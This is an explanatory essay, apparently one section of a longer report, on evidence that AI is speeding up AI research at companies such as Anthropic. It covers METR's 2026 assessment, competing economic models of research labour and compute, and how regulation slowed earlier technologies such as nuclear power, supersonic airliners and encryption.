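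Together these steps put software efficiency between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below its limit when AI research is first fully automated. Davidson and Houlden say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. Training efficiency rose by an estimated four orders of magnitude, or slightly more, from 2012 to 2023, so even the low end is well beyond any gain on record.

The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed, but software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The returns to research, r, start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the fixed supply of experiments. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers r by the same amount, so that r reaches 0 at the limit.

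Under this rule, acceleration ends when r falls to 1, long before software reaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in orders of magnitude. The table shows how much software has improved by that point.

| Distance to the limit | Acceleration ends after, if r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 10-fold gain | 3,000-fold |
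| 11 orders of magnitude | 70-fold | 3 million-fold |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 460-fold | 2 billion-fold |

A distant limit matters mainly because r falls more slowly when the limit is further away. But the steady fall in r is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse early if further progress needs huge experiments.

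Across many runs with values drawn from these ranges, the simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that AI will make at least three years' progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and an 18 per cent chance that it will make at least ten years' progress. The second figure rises to 32 per cent in a version where AI gradually takes over research. Another version, which allows for the time needed to retrain models, gives results similar to the original's.

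The one-year results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone must advance six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Their range gives a 60 per cent chance of an initial speed-up at least that large. Ten years of progress in one needs a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17 per cent chance. A simulation that held the initial pace constant for a year would therefore produce almost the same figures.

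Feedback matters more over shorter periods. In 12 per cent of the runs, ten years of progress happens in four months. No initial speed-up in the range is large enough to produce this on its own, so these runs get there because progress accelerates after the start.

### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem requires, can sometimes prove that an algorithm has almost no room for improvement. Sorting a list is the standard example. Comparing two items has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k starting orders. A list of a million items has so many possible orders that any method based on comparisons needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than 19 million for a list of that length.

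For most important problems, however, theorists could prove only much weaker limits, so they relied on unproven assumptions. One of the most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Checking every combination of values for *n* variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(c·n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. A stronger version held that, as the conditions involve more variables, no method does much better than checking every combination.

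Theorists used these assumptions to argue that other algorithms were close to optimal. One was the textbook method for computing edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. It takes about *n*² steps for texts of length *n*. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a method taking only *n*^1.9 steps could be used to solve logic problems faster than the strong hypothesis allows, so anyone who believed the hypothesis had good reason to stop looking for such a method.

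In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore also its strong version, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where *n* is the number of variables, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as problems grow. If the exponent were n/log₂ n, for illustration, a problem with 1,024 variables would take about 2^102 steps instead of 2^1024, but even 2^102 is far too many for any computer.

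Backurs and Indyk showed that a faster method for edit distance would disprove the strong hypothesis. Their result is still correct, but the hypothesis is now known to be false, so the result is no longer evidence against a faster method. The refutation alone doesn't provide one, because a quick way to solve logic problems doesn't automatically give a quick way to compare texts. Many other claims that known algorithms were nearly optimal lost their support in the same way.

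The new algorithms also apply directly to some other problems, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with three variables for each point, so the algorithms solve it in less than exponential time too.

These results are only loosely related to the limits of AI software. Complexity theory mostly concerns exact answers in the worst case, while developers need methods that work well on typical problems. Even while most theorists believed the hypothesis, SAT solvers improved quickly for years because practical problems often have a structure that programs can exploit.

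Even for the arithmetic inside a model, the simplest limits don't rule out large improvements. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two grids of *n* rows and *n* columns, the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications, while the obvious minimum is about n² steps, since the answer contains n² numbers. With 10,000 rows, the two differ by a factor of about 10,000. Limits on matrix multiplication also don't prevent developers from redesigning a model to need fewer multiplications. Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude therefore rests on comparisons with the brain, and no theorem supports either end.

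## What evidence from AI companies shows about AI speeding up AI research

Even the low end of Forethought's range leaves room for a millionfold gain in software efficiency, so the ultimate limit is unlikely to matter soon. A more immediate question is whether AI has already begun to speed up the research that produces such gains. Public test scores show how fast models improve, but explaining the improvement requires companies' internal records of staff, computing and experiments. In autumn 2026, METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic's records.

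### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models itself.

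Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence Anthropic could publish comes from AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

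That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

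Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that this jump might be temporary, because Mythos Preview was probably an unusually large model. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and its evidence from later unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

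METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It also thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more.

AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR believed that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

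### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI trend, but they have to trust METR on why it got steeper and on whether anything obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR found nothing that would, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers one of METR's main findings. These two conclusions matter most for whether progress can sustain itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check,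 but argued that the redacted details could show competitors how to go faster.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These problems are hard to avoid when outsiders depend on a company's permission. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

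There is little sign that Anthropic exaggerated the speed-up in public. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic considered it plausible in a private version that the overall speed-up was more than twofold, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

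The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold there. The company reaches this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

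### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling may not sound dramatic. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose they used to supply half. Doubling the total then raises their contribution from 0.5 to 1.5, three times the old rate. If they used to supply two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
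2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √labour × √research compute. Without extra research compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up in labour is about tenfold.

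The last step can add a lot. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 0.5, and algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast as usual. Keeping up that pace takes a 6-fold speed-up in labour at the start, about 9-fold after three months, and about 14-fold after six months.

A tenfold speedup here means that each researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, in October. But the figure came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

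The calculation is also very sensitive to METR's estimate of the overall pace. If algorithms used to supply half of progress, the first two steps imply a labour speed-up of 2.6 times if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 25 times if it is 3 times the old one. METR considered either pace possible, so the tenfold figure is a rough central guess.

### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

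Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic did not respond to faster researchers by giving them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to do exactly that. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

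Extra compute is more valuable when researchers have more ideas worth testing. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, the company does best by using *K* times as much research compute. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Dividing the 80 per cent that METR credited to AI in the same way gives 44 per cent to AI and 36 per cent to research compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to other causes.

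The same argument greatly reduces the labour speed-up that Cotra infers. The table uses her equal weights and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed without extra research compute | Labour speed-up needed if research compute rises in step |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 6.25-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 3-fold |

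METR's public findings are consistent with this explanation, because they rule out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. One researcher METR interviewed said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written news site's summary of Tadepalli's post.

The weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what would have been most profitable for Anthropic, rather than from records of what researchers used. Extra chips may also get more expensive as a company needs more, since it has to outbid others or divert chips from training and customers. By Barlark's account, Tadepalli calculates that AI should be credited with the full 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That increase seems steep, but chips were scarce in 2026.

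METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI ultimately caused the whole gain. But part of that gain would not have happened with a fixed number of chips. In Tadepalli's formula, a 2.5-fold rise in labour productivity speeds up software progress 2.5-fold when research compute keeps pace, but only about 1.7-fold when it doesn't. The smaller number is the relevant one for whether software progress can sustain itself.

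### Why lines of code and self-reports mislead

Companies more often publish simpler measures, such as how much code AI writes or how much faster employees feel they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

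A trial that METR ran in 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust self-reports. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but on average they were about 20 per cent slower with it. The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the tools have improved enormously since then and inexperience explained part of the error, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR has not been able to repeat the trial with newer tools, because developers now benefit so much from AI that too many of them are unwilling to work without it.

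People also save the most time on work that matters least. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but might not have made the chart at all without it. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

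Even an accurate fourfold figure could mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which AI assistance is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. One calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work combine according to a Cobb–Douglas function, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other assumptions give the following results.

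| Assumption | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| All code is alike, and researchers spent half their time on it | 2.8-fold |
| The same, but coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute | 2.75- to 2.91-fold |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.3- to 2.7-fold |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8- to 2.1-fold |
| All code is alike, and AI speeds up other work by 30 per cent | 3.2-fold |

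The assumption about how easily coding can replace other work makes surprisingly little difference when coding output has risen about eightfold, because two effects nearly cancel. If other work is a tight bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce that rise, and researchers gain from the time it frees. If coding easily replaces other work, researchers spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

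The quality of the extra code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, the figure in the table, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.6. Researchers may also be producing code that adds little to research, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa's central guess is that output rose 2.5-fold, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

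When researchers' output rises, research as a whole speeds up by less. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula to the 2.8-fold estimate and finds that, with compute unchanged, research speeds up by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8-fold. The amount of code could therefore rise eightfold while the speed of research less than doubles.

METR has since tried measuring AI's help without relying on opinions. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task that a computer could score. It also compared two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Repeating such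 a test with each new model would show whether the gains from one model to the next are growing.

### How much of the research AI does

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic also gives each new model a standard test, in which the model works alone to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

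Claude also did well on a more open-ended problem in AI safety, which tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

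Choosing what to do next was harder for Claude, and people's judgement was still valuable here, though less so than before. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step without showing them what happened later. In 64 per cent of these cases, another copy of Claude that could see the outcome judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice, up from 51 per cent for a model from five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

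AI research does not necessarily get faster when AI does more of the work. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of it. Google DeepMind is a stronger example, because in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

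Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. AI may have become more useful since the October report, or he may have meant any use of AI to build AI, whether or not it changed the trend. The October report is better evidence about pace because it refers to a measured index.

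Ramez Naam inferred a task length of 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. This figure reflects the work people give to AI. A company could speed up its research a lot by giving AI thousands of short tasks.

The contrast between Anthropic and Google suggests that the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of progress. The companies also measure capability with different indexes, which may explain some of the contrast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Figures on compute could help settle the dispute over METR's 80 per cent if companies report experiments and training runs separately.

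### A faster pace and a rising pace

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, that would not show that progress sustains itself, because the speedup from a single boost to research wears off. In the Jones law, a one-time rise in research effort makes progress faster at first, but ideas then get harder to find sooner, and growth returns to its old rate. If effort jumps 2.5-fold, r is 1 and efficiency normally triples every year, software's lead over where it would have been levels off at about ten months.

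Anthropic seems to have done better than that. A full year of algorithmic progress at 2.5 times the old pace would put software 18 months ahead of where the old pace would have put it. If AI was the main cause, its contribution was therefore probably growing during the year, as Cotra argues it had to be.

But the company's other inputs were growing too. Its spending on computing was rising about fourfold a year, and some of that went into training the better models that sped up research. If staff and chips had stayed fixed, AI's contribution might have grown too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the growth rate keeps rising without more staff or chips, and no company has tried holding these fixed. The comparison with the 15 per cent threshold, the gain in research productivity needed from each extra ECI point, is also uncertain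 because nobody has a reliable series of productivity figures.

A second doubling in the pace of progress would be more informative than the first. If Anthropic's AECI scores rose by 10 points in one year and 20 in each of the next two, AI would have raised the pace once. Yearly gains of 10, 20 and 40 points would suggest that progress was compounding, although researchers would still have to subtract the effect of extra chips and staff.

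### Forecasts

Many forecasters expect AI's acceleration of AI research to compound. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's measures of AI-led research and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had been somewhat more cautious in May, when he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

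The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the same doubts about measurement and research compute apply to this forecast.

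METR's result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. That is a good reason to raise expectations, but these forecasts also depend on AI's contribution continuing to grow faster than research gets harder.

Others expect the effect to weaken. In March 2026, Nathan Lambert predicted roughly linear progress because he expected losses to grow as companies add agents and compute. O'Shei, who teaches app development, argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026) that faster coding mostly shifts the bottleneck to chips, power and checking results. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, that bottleneck was already a factor in 2026, and Anthropic eased it by using more chips. Its progress could then slow when it can no longer add chips quickly enough.

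Anthropic also says its exponential trends could turn out to be S-curves, because good research judgement might require a new kind of model or because chips and electricity might run short. It considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. This is limited evidence, because an S-curve can look exponential until it starts to slow. But METR, which saw Anthropic's internal forecasts and data on bottlenecks, also found nothing likely to stop further acceleration within a year. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage or by ideas becoming harder to find therefore looks more likely after 2027 than in 2027, at least at Anthropic.

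## What regulation did to earlier technologies

Governments could slow AI even if chips and ideas stay plentiful. People who expect this often cite nuclear power and supersonic airliners as technologies that law stopped. High costs and physical limits can also stall a technology, and they can act at the same time as regulation. The best evidence for separating these causes comes from the order of events and from places that had the same technology under different rules.

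### Nuclear power

American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 plants and estimated that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, so a switch to more elaborate reactors can't be the whole explanation.

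Other countries controlled the cost of building reactors better than the United States did. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those ever built. In France costs rose by only a few per cent a year. In South Korea they fell by roughly half between the early 1970s and 2008, even though its standard reactor descended from an American design. This is good evidence that rising costs were not physically unavoidable.

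Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that these figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and that the paper ignores problems with the French data. Interest matters because delay is one of the main ways regulation can raise costs. If a company spends evenly during construction and borrows at 8 per cent, interest adds about 22 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 64 per cent if it takes twelve. But South Korea has built its reactors quickly, so including interest would probably widen the cost gap with the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that hardly anyone independent has checked the Korean figures, which is a greater worry.

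It is harder to say how much of the American rise came from regulation. Between 1976 and 1987 the cost of one Westinghouse design rose sharply, and 72 per cent of the increase was in indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to the government database that recorded these costs, the causes were new safety rules, the redesign and rework that followed them, and low morale among workers. Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* notes that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of bad management and design decisions. Some of the rules also had good reasons, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

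Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the effect of safety regulation from other causes for one part of a nuclear plant, the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Another 30 per cent came from research and development, including a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from workers getting less done for reasons not directly tied to safety rules. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

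The 30 per cent applies only to the containment building's cost increase, though people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the increase for entire plants. The building's direct cost was just 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. Regulation's true share of the building's cost increase is probably above 30 per cent, because safety was also one motive for the new design and regulation may have contributed to the low morale. Nobody has a comparable figure for entire plants.

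Demand for new reactors had also collapsed before regulation was at its tightest. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* emphasises the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which delays grew and the plants under construction, about a third of the American fleet, became far more expensive. But utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, most of them because electricity use was growing more slowly, borrowing was expensive and construction costs were rising. Regulation made American reactors more expensive, and utilities that no longer needed much new capacity had little reason to buy them.

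### Supersonic airliners

Airliners today fly at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but the ban may not explain why airliners haven't become faster.

Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, at the end of January 1973. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not adopt its ban on civil supersonic flight over land until 27 March, which suggests that the ban was not the reason. The airlines may have seen it coming, since AFP (1973) reported that people had long expected the decision, but the reasons they gave had little to do with it. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* reported that Pan Am had calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The manufacturers wanted $46 million for a plane with at most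 128 seats, more than five times as much per seat as a 747 with 375 seats, which cost $25 million.

Flights over the ocean are a better test, because the ban did not affect them. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French state airlines, which lost money on them in almost all of the first five years. London to New York was the only profitable route. The Soviet Union had no such ban and flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, overland between Moscow and Alma-Ata. Passenger service lasted seven months. The Tu-144 was a worse aircraft than Concorde, but its fuel consumption was a problem even for an airline that did not have to make a profit.

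Physics also matters, because any aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. When the US military tested booms over St Louis in the early 1960s, 90 per cent of the residents interviewed said the noise interfered with their lives. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says the agency chose to ban supersonic speeds in 1973 because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom.

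The ban may still have closed off the smaller market for supersonic business jets. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that manufacturers saw no point in building a supersonic business jet that had to slow down over land. Business jet customers care less about fuel, and a few hundred sales might have paid for better engines and wings. Boom sells supersonic aircraft, so it has an interest in the argument. It also believes there is a market for more than 1,000 small supersonic airliners even with the ban in place, which makes the ban look less decisive.

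In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency published its proposal in July 2026, about seven months late, and took comments until 17 August. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure of the boom at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. In practice that would limit early aircraft to speeds not far above the speed of sound, at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in March requiring the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and that a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The proposal was not yet a final rule in August.

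### Drug discovery

Over time, drug companies have faced stricter rules and stronger competition from older drugs. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about 80-fold. The paper calls this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

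"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency", a 2012 paper, proposes the "cautious regulator" as one cause of the decline. Each disaster leads to stricter rules, which regulators seldom relax afterwards. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In the following years, fewer new drugs reached the market per dollar of R&D spending. That figure recovered briefly in the 1990s, when the FDA, the American drug regulator, cleared a backlog of applications and approved HIV drugs quickly.

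Another cause is what Scannell and colleagues call the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if the Beatles' catalogue were free, nobody tired of it and every new song had to be better. New drugs face a similar problem because old ones keep working and become cheap once their patents expire. Trials also have to be bigger when the existing treatment is better. With standard statistical methods, a trial needs about 430 patients in each group to detect a fall in the death rate from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and about 6,700 to detect a further fall to 4 per cent. A regulator that asked for less evidence would not remove this problem, because doctors and insurers would still want a reason to pay for the new drug.

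Scannell and colleagues also blame overspending and too much faith in laboratory screening, and they did not measure each cause's share. The decline continued through both strict and lenient periods, which counts against regulation as the main cause, but the changes after 1962 and in the 1990s suggest that it mattered. A 2020 follow-up co-written by Scannell found that the decline had stopped around 2010, partly because companies had moved towards rare diseases. That doesn't settle how much regulation contributed either, since regulators accept smaller trials for rare diseases and new drugs for them also have few existing ones to outperform.

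### Cloning and modified crops

After Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries responded by banning human cloning. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Cost and biology were also obstacles at first, as Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. But success rates improved, companies now clone dogs and horses for customers, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Researchers could probably have cloned a person by now if they had pursued it as seriously as they pursued cloning horses.

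Law can't fully explain the restraint on human cloning, because the United States never passed a federal ban. Scientists overwhelmingly thought it wrong and dangerous to try, and few people wanted a clone, since infertile couples had other ways to have children. One person can break this kind of restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most of his profession opposed this as firmly as cloning. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born.

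Genetically modified crops spread quickly in the Americas and parts of Asia and now cover about 200 million hectares. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998, resumed in 2004 and later let member countries ban the growing of approved crops. EU farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

European shoppers disliked genetically modified food, so weak demand might explain why Europe grew so little of it as well as the law does. Romania helps to separate the two explanations. Its farmers were growing more than 100,000 hectares of modified soya in 2006 and stopped in 2007, when the country joined the EU, which did not allow the crop. In Spain, where insect-resistant modified maize was legal and the insect was a serious pest, farmers planted it on nearly a third of their maize fields at the peak. The law therefore held back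 cultivation but did not stop the technology. Companies moved their research to the Americas, and European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a weapon. Companies could usually export software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using some 120 computers. The version for American customers used 128-bit keys, which made the same attack hopeless because each extra bit doubles the work.

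The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Foreign companies also wrote their own software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

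US export controls on encryption weakened the security of ordinary products for a long time, though anyone who really wanted strong encryption could get it. For years, many people outside the United States used weak encryption because it came with popular browsers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

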